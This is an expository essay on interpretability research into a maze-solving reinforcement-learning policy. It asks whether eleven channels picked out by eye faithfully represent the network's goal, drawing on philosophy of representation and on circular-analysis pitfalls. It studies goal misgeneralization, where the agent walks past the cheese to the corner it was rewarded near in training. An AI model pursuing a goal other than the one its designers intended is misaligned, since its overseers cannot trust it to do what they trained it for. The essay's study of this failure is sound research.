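# Do channels picked out by eye capture a neural network's own representation of its goal?

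## The maze agent and its eleven channels

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. One of its aims is to find out what goal a network is pursuing. Behaviour alone can mislead, because two networks with different goals may act alike in every situation anyone has tried. If researchers could locate a goal among the numbers a network computes, they could better predict how the network will act in new situations, and perhaps change the goal directly.

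In 2023, researchers studied a neural network that moves a cartoon mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. They looked through pictures of the network's internal activity, picked out eleven patterns that seemed to follow the cheese, and described them as representations of a goal. Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues (2023) reported the work in an online post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, and Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) extended it in a paper of the same title.

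### The parts of a policy network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes numbers as input (here, the pixels of an image), passes them through a series of layers and outputs numbers. One run from input to output is a forward pass, and each number the network computes along the way is an activation. After training, the parameters stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

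A policy network is a neural network that outputs probabilities for actions. The maze network takes an image of the maze and gives a probability to each of five options: up, down, left, right or stay put. Its designers trained it by reinforcement learning. They let it act, gave a numerical reward when it reached the cheese, and had an algorithm adjust the parameters so that moves leading to reward became more probable. They never showed it the correct move or wrote a goal into it, so anyone who wants to know what the trained network pursues has to study it.

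The maze network consists mostly of convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies small filters, which are blocks of learned weights, at every position of its input. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel, with each result stored at the matching position. A filter that responds to yellow, for example, would produce a channel with high values where the cheese is and low values elsewhere. If the cheese moved left, the high values would move left too, because the filter is the same at every position. This property, called equivariance, lets a person read a channel as a rough map of the maze.

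The maze network also has residual connections, which add the input of a group of layers to that group's output. If a channel holds 0.6 at some position and the group computes 0.1 for it, the next layer receives 0.7. Each of these groups begins with a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, so negative activations cannot reach the group's filters. Turner and colleagues point out that these activations can still influence the mouse's moves through the residual connection, which bypasses the group.

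### Three ways to intervene

A channel that varies with the position of the cheese might still not affect where the mouse goes. To test whether it does, researchers change some activations partway through a forward pass, let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the resulting behaviour with the original.

Ablation removes the information in some activations, for example by setting them to zero. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), a later study of the same network, reports zeroing one channel, in the last convolutional layer, whose activations tended to be high when the mouse went up. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is seldom useful, the altered network found the cheese 52% of the time, compared with 40% for the original.

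Resampling replaces some activations with those the network computes on another input, the donor. An experimenter might run the network on a maze with the cheese at the left, copy in a channel's activations from a maze with the cheese at the right, and see whether the mouse now goes right. Unlike zeros, the replacement values are ones the network produces on some maze.

In direct editing, the experimenter writes chosen values into a channel. For example, they might put one large positive number in the upper part of the channel and see whether the mouse heads for the upper part of the maze. An edit retargets the mouse if it sends the mouse to a place the experimenter chose.

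### The agent and its training

The team used an existing network from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues wanted to produce agents that keep their skills in a new environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits the idea behind the maze to Evan Hubinger, who in 2019 proposed a navigation task in which the target's location would be a misleading stand-in for the target itself.

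Langosco and colleagues adapted the task from the maze game in Procgen, a set of video-game environments that a program generates afresh for each episode. The mazes range from 3 by 3 squares to 25 by 25, and the program surrounds the smaller ones with wall to fill the same grid. They contain no loops, so there is only one shortest route between any two squares. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. Its only reward is 10 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a close variant in which an episode also ends after 500 steps if the agent has not reached its target.

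In the original Procgen game, the cheese can be anywhere in the maze. Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen networks with the cheese confined to a top-right region, whose size varied by network from the single corner square to 15 by 15 squares. The network with the eleven channels is the fifth, and its cheese was always in the top-right 5 by 5 squares during training. It trained on 100,000 mazes over 200 million time steps, by which point a network of this kind reaches the cheese in practically every training episode.

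The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. It has no memory, so each move depends only on the current image, a 64 by 64 colour picture of the whole maze. Its design follows an earlier reinforcement-learning system, IMPALA, with three blocks in sequence. Each block has one convolutional layer, then a pooling step that shrinks the grids by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, then two residual groups of two convolutional layers each. After the third block, the final layers combine information from the whole image at once and turn it into probabilities for moves. Before that, information travels across the grid only in short steps, because each filter covers a few neighbouring positions.

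The network is of interest because of how it behaves when the cheese is outside the training region. Sometimes the mouse goes to the cheese. Sometimes it passes the cheese and goes to the top-right corner, where the cheese was during training. In a few mazes it does neither. Mini and colleagues measured this behavior on mazes with a decision square, where the mouse must choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner. They ran the network on 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the 5 by 5 training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

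They then asked whether features of the maze predict which way the mouse goes. Three distances were stable predictors: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, the path distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The mouse is less likely to go to the cheese as any of them grows. A statistical model with these three features predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes, against 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". This is a moderate improvement, and much of the mouse's behaviour at the decision square remains unexplained. The third predictor is the odd one, because an agent that only wanted to reach its reward soon would care about the path distance to the cheese and not the straight-line distance.

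### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for when an agent keeps its capabilities in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible, as a mouse would if it bumped into walls. The mouse that passes the cheese by shows goal misgeneralization because it finds its way through an unfamiliar maze but goes to an empty corner.

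They also give a formal version, which compares two explanations of the path $\tau$ that the agent takes in the new environment. On one explanation the agent is pursuing some reward function $R$. Since nobody knows which, the probability of the path is an average over the candidates, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

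Under the rival explanation, the agent is a device, a rule that maps observations to actions without a goal, and a similar average over possible rules gives $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. Langosco and colleagues computed both quantities only for artificial paths in a simple grid, without using the cheese network, because the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. In that grid, the measure classified paths to the target's old location as goal-directed and paths that wandered at random as not goal-directed.

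Both versions of the definition concern behaviour, so a network could satisfy them with its goal in one channel, spread over hundreds, or in no identifiable form. The definition also doesn't explain why this network pursues both the cheese and the corner. The size of the training region is plainly part of the reason. Agents trained with the cheese always in the very corner ignored it elsewhere, and agents trained with larger regions found randomly placed cheese more often. The network trained with the 5 by 5 region falls between these extremes.

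The order of learning may also matter. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* offers what it calls a wild guess: the mouse first learned to head for the corner, then began learning to go to the cheese, and training stopped before the first habit had gone. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar when they trained 96 other maze agents on one target object and then on a second. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. But they imposed the two stages, whereas any such sequence in the cheese network would have arisen within a single training run, so their result makes the guess more plausible without confirming it.

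### How the team found the channels

Turner, Grietzer and Mini focused on the output of the first residual group in the second block, a layer that comes after eight of the network's fifteen convolutional layers. It has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. The maze has up to 25 by 25 squares, so an activation does not correspond exactly to any one square, but its position in the grid still indicates a region of the maze.

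The team came to study this layer's channels through another experiment. They ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese and recorded the difference in activations. They called this difference the "cheese vector" and subtracted it from later forward passes to make the mouse ignore the cheese. Peli Grietzer then went through the channels where the difference appeared, using a maze editor written by Ulisse Mini and a display written by Alex Turner that redrew the activations whenever the maze changed. Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive values, usually around 0.6, at the location of the cheese and negative values, usually around −0.2, elsewhere.

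Next he set channel 55 to zero and examined the effect in dozens of mazes, using plots that show which way the mouse would tend to go from each square. Turner and colleagues wrote that the ablation "reliably but subtly decreased the intensity of cheese-seeking", and he noticed no other effect on behaviour. He judged this from the plots and did not measure it, but it gave the team reason to think that the channel influenced the mouse's behaviour.

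Grietzer and Turner then looked through all 128 channels of the layer for others like channel 55. Ablation had helped single out that channel, but they chose the full set by eye, picking the channels whose pattern moved when they moved the cheese. They ended with eleven: channels 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113.

### What Mini and colleagues claimed

Mini and colleagues concluded from these channels that the network contains "redundant, distributed, and retargetable goal representations", and to their knowledge they were the first to pinpoint such representations in a trained policy network. They called the representations redundant because eleven channels follow the cheese, distributed because they are spread over many parts of the network, and retargetable because editing the channels can change where the mouse goes.

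Although the eleven channels are redundant, they are not interchangeable. Turner and colleagues found that a large positive value in channel 88 affects the mouse in much the same way as one in channel 55, but the same edit in channel 42 has an effect only in certain parts of the maze. They also said they did not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses any of the eleven.

The claim rests on the hypothesis that the eleven channels depend only on the position of the cheese in the image, that the layer's other 117 channels may depend on anything in the image, and that the mouse's moves result from both together. The team tested this by resampling, and found that behaviour changed more when the cheese in the donor maze was in a different place than when it was in the same place. They also redirected the mouse by editing the eleven channels, though less successfully than by moving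 the cheese.

These experiments started from eleven channels that Grietzer and Turner had already picked out by eye, in which a person can watch the cheese move. Training favoured parameters that brought the mouse to the cheese, whether or not a person could interpret the resulting activations. The network might carry the same information in other channels, or in combinations of channels that each look like noise on their own. The eleven channels may therefore be only the part of the network's representation of its goal that a person can recognise.

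## What "faithful" and "intrinsic" mean here

The sentence "these channels represent the goal" combines at least five claims. Each needs its own test, because evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

To define both terms exactly, we can take the layer that Grietzer and Turner searched and split its activations into two parts. Let $z$ be the activations of the candidate, which is any set of channels proposed as the representation, and let $w$ be all the other activations in the layer. Both depend on the cheese's location, $c$, and on everything else in the image, $m$, including the walls and the mouse. The later layers receive only $z$ and $w$ and turn them into move probabilities, $f(z, w)$.

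The candidate tracks the cheese if its activations $z$ change when the cheese moves and the rest of the image stays the same. In symbols, $z(c, m) \neq z(c', m)$ for some maze $m$ and some pair of cheese locations $c$ and $c'$.

The network uses the candidate if copying in its activations from the same maze with the cheese moved changes the mouse's behaviour, at least in some mazes:

$$f(z(c', m),\, w(c, m)) \neq f(z(c, m),\, w(c, m))$$

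Use implies tracking, because copying in identical activations would change nothing.

The candidate is specific if it affects behaviour only through the location of the cheese. Copying in its activations from a different maze, with the cheese in the same place, should then make no difference in any maze:

$$f(z(c, m'),\, w(c, m)) = f(z(c, m),\, w(c, m))$$

It is complete if everything about the cheese's location that affects behaviour passes through it. In that case, moving the cheese for the candidate alone has the same effect as moving it for the whole network:

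$$f(z(c', m),\, w(c, m)) = f(z(c', m),\, w(c', m))$$

The claim that the candidate represents a goal has no such equation. It means that the activations stand for something the agent's behaviour serves to bring about, such as the mouse being at the cheese, and not only for a fact about the maze, such as the cheese being in the upper left. A candidate could pass all the other tests and still be closer to a belief than to a motivation.

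Here, a candidate is faithful if it meets all three criteria of use, specificity and completeness. It then carries all the information about the cheese's location that the network relies on, and has no other effect. It is hard to find a small set of channels that is both specific and complete, though either property is easy to get alone. All 128 channels of the layer together are complete, since nothing reaches the later layers by another route, and an empty set of channels is specific.

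In a real network the equations hold only approximately, so faithfulness comes in degrees. For example, Mini and colleagues found that replacing the eleven channels' activations with those from another maze with the cheese in the same place sometimes changed the mouse's most likely move. They inferred that the channels also have a weak effect on behaviour through something other than the cheese.

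### Small networks that separate the claims

Some invented networks show that one of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose the cheese is either on the left ($c = -1$) or on the right ($c = 1$), and an unrelated wall is either absent ($m = -1$) or present ($m = 1$). Each network has a candidate activation $z$, one other activation $w$ and an output $y$. The higher $y$ is, the more likely the mouse is to go right.

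| Network | $z$ | $w$ | $y$ | Tracking | Use | Specificity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unread copy | $c$ | $c$ | $w$ | yes | no | yes | no |
| Shared work | $c$ | $c$ | $z + w$ | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Mixed channel | $c + m/2$ | $0$ | $z$ | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Switch | $1$ | $c$ | $z \times w$ | no | no | yes | no |
| Wall-follower | $m$ | $0$ | $z$ | no | no | no | yes |

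In the unread copy, $z$ tracks the cheese's position perfectly but has zero outgoing weight. Anyone who watched $z$ while moving the cheese would conclude that it was the cheese channel, even though changing $z$ cannot affect the mouse.

In the network with shared work, $y$ is 2 when the cheese is on the right. Copying in $z = -1$ from a maze with the cheese on the left lowers $y$ to 0, so the mouse no longer prefers either side. Actually moving the cheese would lower $y$ to −2, so changing the candidate alone produces only half of the full change.

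The mixed channel passes on everything about the cheese, but it also responds to the wall. With the cheese on the right, $y$ is 1.5 or 0.5 depending on the wall.

The switch has the same value in every maze, so it carries no information about the cheese. Setting it to zero still eliminates cheese-seeking, because the switch multiplies the activation that does carry the information. This matters for Grietzer's ablation of channel 55, because zeroing that channel removes the peak at the cheese but also raises the negative values elsewhere. Either change might have weakened cheese-seeking.

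The wall-follower counts as complete only because the cheese does not affect its behaviour, so there is nothing for the candidate to miss. Completeness is therefore informative only for an agent that responds to the cheese.

### Three meanings of "intrinsic"

People who ask whether a representation is intrinsic to a network may have different questions in mind.

They may be asking whether the network represents the cheese independently of any observer. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed criteria for when part of a language-processing network represents a property. She notes the dispute over whether language models have meaning "independently of human interpretation", and avoids it by stipulating the task that the network performs. Experiments on the maze network can establish what causes what, but they can't answer this question alone,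 because two philosophers could accept every result and still disagree about whether the causes amount to representation.

They may instead be asking whether the candidate is a code in the network's own units. Channels are part of the architecture a designer chose before training, and the trained network's computation may divide into different units. In their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) call it naive to break a network into its architectural components, partly because single neurons often respond to several kinds of thing. Suppose one channel computes $c + m$ and another computes $c - m$, where $c$ is the signal for the cheese and $m$ is the signal for the wall. If the next layer adds them, the wall signal cancels and leaves $2c$, so the sum represents the cheese cleanly even though neither channel does. Experiments can compare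 channels with sums of channels on use, specificity and completeness, but they can't rule out a better unit that nobody has thought to test.

The remaining question is whether the network itself uses the information or only an outside decoder can extract it. Extraction is a weak standard because the input image contains the exact location of the cheese, so a good enough decoder could find it before the network has computed anything. In the unread copy, a decoder would recover the cheese's location from $z$ without error, even though the network ignores $z$. Intervening on the activations directly tests whether the network uses the information, and use, specificity and completeness define what to look for. This is the reading that makes "does the set capture the network's own representation?" an empirical question.

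### Shea: correlations that explain success

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, offers an account on which representation is a fact independent of observers. It starts from correlation. A state $F$ of one thing carries information about a state $G$ of another if it changes the probability of $G$:

$$P(G \mid F) \neq P(G)$$

Correlations of this kind are very common, so Shea adds conditions. A system can exploit a correlation only if it holds across some region for a single reason. He imagines someone who learns that a certain shade of green on meat signals harmful bacteria, and then avoids leaves of that colour. If the leaves are poisonous for an unrelated reason, the person is right to avoid them only by accident.

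The correlation must also help explain how the system performs its task. For Shea, a task is an outcome that the system produces robustly in varied circumstances and that some process, such as learning from feedback, has stabilised. A component represents a condition if its correlation with that condition explains this success directly, through the steps of the system's algorithm. Shea calls such a correlation unmediated explanatory information.

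Channel 55 is a promising candidate on this account. Reward stabilised the outcome of reaching the cheese, and a peak at the cheese's position could explain how the mouse reaches it. But a peak outside the training region never led the mouse to a reward. Shea argues that someone who learns from a few trees that the number of rings matches a tree's age can apply the rule to a tree with forty-two rings, even if they have never seen so many, because the reason for the correlation is the same. Channel 55 presumably peaks at cheese in the bottom left for the same reason as at cheese in the top right, since the same filter produces both peaks.

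Shea's account also narrows down what the channel represents. The channel's correlation with yellow patches would explain the mouse's success only if we added that yellow patches in these mazes are cheese. Its correlation with cheese would explain that success without the extra fact, so cheese is the better candidate on Shea's account. The account leaves open whether the channel represents "cheese" or "a place worth reaching". Shea accepts this kind of indeterminacy in his own example, a simple machine that moves along a line to a power source.

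The theory comes with a practical test. If a component carries the right kind of information, strengthening the correlation should make success more likely, and weakening it should make success less likely. Shea warns that the test can fail when a backup mechanism maintains performance. Channel 55 has ten possible backups among the other channels picked by eye, so the subtle effect of ablating it could mean that the channel matters little or that other channels do the same job.

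On this account, a representation's content depends on the network's history, not on anyone's interpretation. If an exact copy of the maze network formed by chance, channel 55 in the copy would at first represent nothing, because no feedback would have stabilised any of the copy's behaviour. No one could discover this difference by examining the trained network alone.

### Harding: information, use and misrepresentation

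Harding is concerned more with how to test for representation than with what it ultimately is. She uses three conditions that philosophers widely accept. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

To test for information, a researcher trains a probe, a separate classifier that tries to predict the property $Z$ from the activations $h$. If it succeeds on inputs it did not see in training, the activations must carry information in the standard mathematical sense:

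$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activations, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing them. For channel 55, the probe could be as simple as taking the position of the highest activation, which should usually find the cheese, given the pattern Grietzer described.

Use is harder to test. The idea is to reduce the information about $Z$, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse. But nobody knows how the later layers decode the activations. Harding therefore uses simple, successful probes as stand-ins for the ways the rest of the network might plausibly decode them. An intervention must make all these probes less certain about $Z$ while hardly affecting the predictions of probes for other properties.

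Zeroing channel 55 satisfies the first half of this condition, because a grid of zeros contains no information about where the cheese is. It satisfies the second half only if the channel carries no other information that matters, such as the positions of walls. Harding also requires that the output get worse in an expected way. A mouse that has lost information about the cheese should make worse choices where paths divide, but it should not start bumping into walls. Grietzer's informal observations of the ablation fit this.

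Researchers can test for misrepresentation with a separate intervention, correcting the activations and checking whether behaviour improves. Suppose that in some maze channel 55 peaks at an empty square and the mouse goes there. If moving the peak to the cheese sends the mouse to the cheese, the channel had misrepresented the cheese's location. If the peak is already at the cheese but the mouse walks past it to the top-right corner, the channel needs no correction and the failure lies elsewhere in the network. Goal misgeneralization can therefore occur even when the network represents the cheese's location accurately.

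*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) keeps versions of Harding's information and use criteria for beliefs in language models but considers misrepresentation redundant. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also drops misrepresentation, and objects that tying representation to one task makes the resulting claims less general. In the maze network, whether channel 55 meets the use criterion might depend on which mazes the researcher counts as the task. On the training mazes, heading for the top-right corner brings the mouse close to the cheese anyway, so removing the information in channel 55 might do little harm. Removing it could do much more harm in mazes where the cheese can be anywhere.

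### Egan and Dennett: the interpreter's part

Other philosophers give the interpreter a larger role. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, the physical state that has the causal effects, from its content, what it is about. She thinks vehicles are real, but that content belongs to a "gloss" theorists add to help explain the system. Their purposes partly determine which content they choose.

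Egan's example is the state in a frog's brain that triggers its tongue. Philosophers have proposed that the state represents a fly, frog food or a small dark moving thing. Egan thinks the answer depends only on what one wants to explain. "Fly" suits an explanation of the frog's place in its environment, while "small dark moving thing" suits an explanation of how its visual system works. Similarly, "cheese" suits an explanation of how the mouse earns its reward, and "yellow patch" might suit an explanation of what the filters compute.

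This doesn't allow theorists to assign any content they like. Egan writes that they could interpret a system's states as stock prices only if the states followed the market. They must also be able to explain how the system uses those states. So even on her view, calling channel 55 a cheese channel requires evidence that it tracks the cheese and that the network uses it. She adds that a content label can serve as a placeholder while a theory is incomplete. That seems to fit the label here, since Turner and colleagues knew little about how the later layers use the channels.

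Egan's critics think that she gives content too small a role. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* argues that in some areas of cognitive science content is part of the theory itself. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, find realism about vehicles and pragmatism about content an uneasy combination. Egan answered in *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies* that objective facts constrain content, but that theorists' interests have to supplement them. Much of this dispute doesn't need to be settled to study the eleven channels. Egan and Shea would disagree about whether the channels have the content "cheese" without an interpreter, but both would want to know what the channels correlate with and how they affect the mouse.

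In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) takes a position between treating mental states as solid inner objects and treating them as fictions. He proposes that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item. One of his examples is a frame of 900 dots, which can be described as "ten black, then ten white, and so on, with these exceptions." This is shorter than the full list if there are few exceptions. Channel 55 passes a similar test, because giving one value for the cheese's position, another for everywhere else, and a list of exceptions is shorter than listing all 256 activations.

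A pattern can be real on this definition "whether or not anyone can concoct" the short description. Dennett points out that we would no longer see the bars in his frame if someone printed the same data in another notation, and that creatures with other senses might see patterns we miss. A channel that looks like noise on Turner's display could therefore contain a pattern as real as the one in channel 55. But compressibility doesn't show that a network uses a pattern, since the unread copy is as compressible as any activation that guides the mouse. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data science undermines Dennett's justification for the compressibility criterion.

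### The sceptical argument

Dennett's invisible patterns are the core of the doubt about channels picked by eye. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Grietzer and Turner included a channel only if they could see its pattern move with the cheese.
2. The activations that guide the mouse to the cheese need not form patterns that a person can see, because training selected parameters for the reward they earned.
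3. Therefore, the channels that Grietzer and Turner picked need not be the ones that guide the mouse to the cheese.

The first premise describes what they did, leaving aside the biases of human vision. Evidence from other networks supports the second. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. The network used Fourier transforms, which break numbers down into waves, rather than carrying digits as people might, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

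If both premises are true, it follows only that the selection need not match the network's code. Imagine a network in which one channel visibly carries the cheese's location and the later layers use no other information about the cheese. Picking by eye would find exactly the right channel. Now add two channels that each look like a jumble of walls but whose sum gives the cheese's location, and suppose the later layers use that sum too. Picking by eye would find the same visible channel and miss the other two. Both premises are true of both networks, so we can't use the argument to determine which one we have.

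It also doesn't indicate how large a gap to expect. Visual inspection is relatively well suited to the maze network, because the network's channels keep the layout of the maze. The same method would probably find much less in a network that scrambled positions early on.

Only experiments can provide evidence of an actual gap. Moving the cheese redirected the mouse better than editing the channels did, so Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has cheese-seeking mechanisms they had not identified.

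## Choosing channels by looking at them

How much we should trust Grietzer and Turner's choice of the eleven channels depends on which patterns people can notice in an activation map and whether the later experiments were independent of that choice.

### What people notice and what they miss

Mini and colleagues colour positive activations red, so their pictures of channel 55 show a red patch that follows the cheese. People are good at spotting a small patch moving against a still background, so a channel is easy to recognise by eye if it responds strongly, in one place, close to the cheese. But a channel could also carry the cheese's location in a response that is weak, spread out and far from the cheese.

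The network might spread the information thinly over many channels. Suppose that in each of $n$ channels the cheese raises the activation at its position by $s$, while differences in the nearby walls make the same activation vary by about $\sigma$. If this variation is independent from channel to channel, adding the channels together multiplies the signal by $n$ but the variation only by $\sqrt{n}$. The ratio of signal to variation in the sum is then

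$$\frac{n s}{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma} = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{s}{\sigma}$$

With $s = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, the ratio is 0.5 in a single channel, so a person would struggle to see the cheese there. In the sum of 100 channels, the ratio is 5 and the cheese would be obvious. Convolutional filters compute weighted sums of channels, so the next layer could use this code as easily as a bright spot.

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had a similar problem with the maze network. In its first convolutional layer, they saw no channel that activated specifically at the cheese or the mouse. When they grouped positions with similar activations across all 64 channels, some groups corresponded to the cheese and others to the mouse. They compare inspecting channels one at a time to looking at the red, green and blue parts of the maze image separately. The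 yellow cheese is obvious in the full image, but finding it in the separate parts requires comparing their brightness at each point.

Trim and Grayston labelled the groups by hand and seem to have relied mainly on one maze, so this is a demonstration rather than a measurement. They also found the groups much harder to interpret in the layer that contains the eleven channels. At an earlier layer, where again no single map peaked at the cheese, they suggested that the network might be ignoring it. But channel 55 tracks the cheese in a later layer, so information about the cheese must pass through the earlier one in some form.

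A channel can also mark things with negative values. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which an agent pushes boxes onto target squares. Many of its channels mark the squares from which a box will later move in a certain direction, and some use negative activations to do so. Anyone looking only for bright spots would miss these. Negative values also help the network plan. They appear where a planned path runs into a wall, then spread back along the path and erase it. When Taufeeque and colleagues made these values positive in one level, the network planned a path straight through the wall.

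In many of the Sokoban channels, the pattern also lies a square or two away from the squares it describes, and the researchers had to correct for this before drawing their pictures.

In other channels the overall level matters more than the position of any spot. In channel 121 of the maze network, the "go up" channel from *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, the signal is the total activation. In two mazes where the path to the cheese led up, the activations summed to 35.3 and 36.7. In six where it led elsewhere, the sum was never above 10.4. High values appeared only around the mouse, so someone looking for a spot that follows the cheese would have passed over the channel or taken it for a mouse detector. The paper found it by comparing activations on two mazes that differed by a single wall.

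Some patterns show up only over time. In Sokoban, two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. The Sokoban network stores the later push in a long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term channel once the earlier push is over, so someone looking at the short-term channel at the start would see no sign of the later push. The maze network has no memory, so its activations change during an episode only because the mouse moves. But a channel that responded to the cheese only when the mouse was nearby would still show no response to it at the start of most mazes.

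Finally, a channel can respond to both the cheese and something else, such as the walls. If the walls make its activations vary between −2 and 2 and the cheese adds 0.1, moving the cheese barely changes a plot of the activations. Subtracting the activations without the cheese from those with it would leave exactly 0.1. Grietzer started from such differences when he found channel 55, but he and Turner picked the full set by watching whole patterns move.

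A faint pattern may matter more than a bright one, because the next layer multiplies each activation by a weight that the maps don't show. An activation of 0.6 with a weight of 0.1 gives 0.06, while an activation of 0.1 with a weight of 3 gives 0.3.

### Circular analysis

People may also see patterns that hold only in the examples they looked at. Further tests can expose this unless they select examples in the same way.

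Neuroscientists have the same problem when they record from thousands of places in a brain and report on a few. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) warned against "double dipping", using the same data both to choose what to analyse and to analyse it. This distorts the results unless the quantity measured is independent of the criterion for choosing. When they applied widely used methods to pure noise, they found effects that were not there.

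Suppose none of a layer's 128 channels tracks the cheese, and each gets a tracking score that is pure noise, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The eleven highest scores will average about 1.8, which looks like strong tracking. If we score those eleven channels again on new data, their average will be about 0.

The distortion also affects real signals. MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, describes a simulated brain region that responds equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. Researchers who locate the region by looking for places that respond more to A than to D are more likely to pick places where noise happens to favour A. In the simulation, the region selected this way seemed to respond more to A than to B (p < 0.01). Selecting the region with independent data removed the difference.

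Begley reports in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer* that Kriegeskorte's team found at least one case of double dipping in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in one year. Researchers can double dip by eye as well as by computer. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* cites a study in which researchers chose which time windows to analyse after looking at plots of the difference between conditions.

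The maze network is a more favourable case because it always computes the same activations for the same image, so chance can affect the results only through the choice of mazes. A channel that responds to a certain arrangement of walls might seem to follow the cheese in a few mazes, but is unlikely to keep doing so when someone moves the cheese around many mazes. It is therefore reasonable to accept that the eleven channels track the cheese. The risk of circularity is greater for claims about how strongly they track it, how many such channels there are, and how they affect behaviour.

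Mini and colleagues' pictures of the eleven channels are circular evidence that the channels track the goal, since Grietzer and Turner chose them because they appeared to track it. The number eleven is similarly weak evidence that the representation is redundant, because it depends on how clear a pattern had to be for Grietzer and Turner to count it.

Resampling mostly avoids the problem because it measures the mouse's moves, whereas Grietzer and Turner chose the channels by how their activations looked. The unread copy described earlier would have passed their inspection but failed this test.

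The selection was not fully independent of the channels' effects on behaviour, because Grietzer had already seen that ablating channel 55 weakened cheese-seeking. Visual selection may also favour channels with large effects of any kind. As a control, Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of eleven random channels with activations from mazes that had the cheese in the same place, which changed the probabilities of moves by 0.60% on average. Doing the same to the chosen eleven changed them by 0.88%, although it would have changed nothing if those channels encoded only the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues acknowledged that their "channel selection could inherently be biased" towards channels with more impact on the mouse's moves. One possible reason is that channels with a visible pattern tend to have large activations, so replacing them disturbs the next layer more. A fairer control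 would use random channels with activations of similar size.

Direct edits also measure behaviour, but the team adjusted their strength to make them work better. They tuned the edit to channel 55 by hand on a single maze, then measured its success on 100 mazes that probably included that one. One maze in a hundred can't have distorted the average much. The risk of distortion would be greater for the seven channels they called "effective" if they chose these by their effects on the same mazes.

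Moving the cheese redirects the mouse better than editing the chosen channels does. Selection bias can't easily explain this difference, because it would make the channels look more important than they are.

The test of channel 121 shows how to avoid circularity. The author found the channel using a single pair of mazes, then checked it on 2,000 random ones and zeroed it in another 1,000. In the notes, the author also interprets eight other channels as signals for particular directions, based only on the original mazes, but says that nobody had checked whether those interpretations hold more widely.

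### Warnings about visual evidence

In 2020, before anyone had inspected the maze network, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that interpretability researchers relied too much on visualisation and intuition, including the assumption that neurons people find easy to interpret must be important. They called for hypotheses that an experiment could refute. The resampling test of the eleven channels is an experiment of this kind. It follows a 2022 method called causal scrubbing, in which researchers state which features of the input a component depends on, randomise everything else, and check whether behaviour stays the same.

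In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described how a common way of interpreting neurons can mislead. They collected the sentences that most activated a given neuron in BERT, a language model. These sentences seemed to share a theme, but the sentences from another dataset that most activated the same neuron seemed to share a different one. Similarly, channel 55 in the maze network might track the cheese in every maze the program generates and still respond to other things in other kinds of images.

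Feature visualisations are artificial images that researchers optimise to activate part of a network strongly. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Robert Geirhos and colleagues modified networks so that these visualisations showed arbitrary pictures, while the networks' behaviour on ordinary images stayed almost the same. A convincing picture can therefore be unrelated to what a network normally does. This result applies less directly to the eleven channels, because Grietzer and Turner looked at activations on mazes rather than at optimised images.

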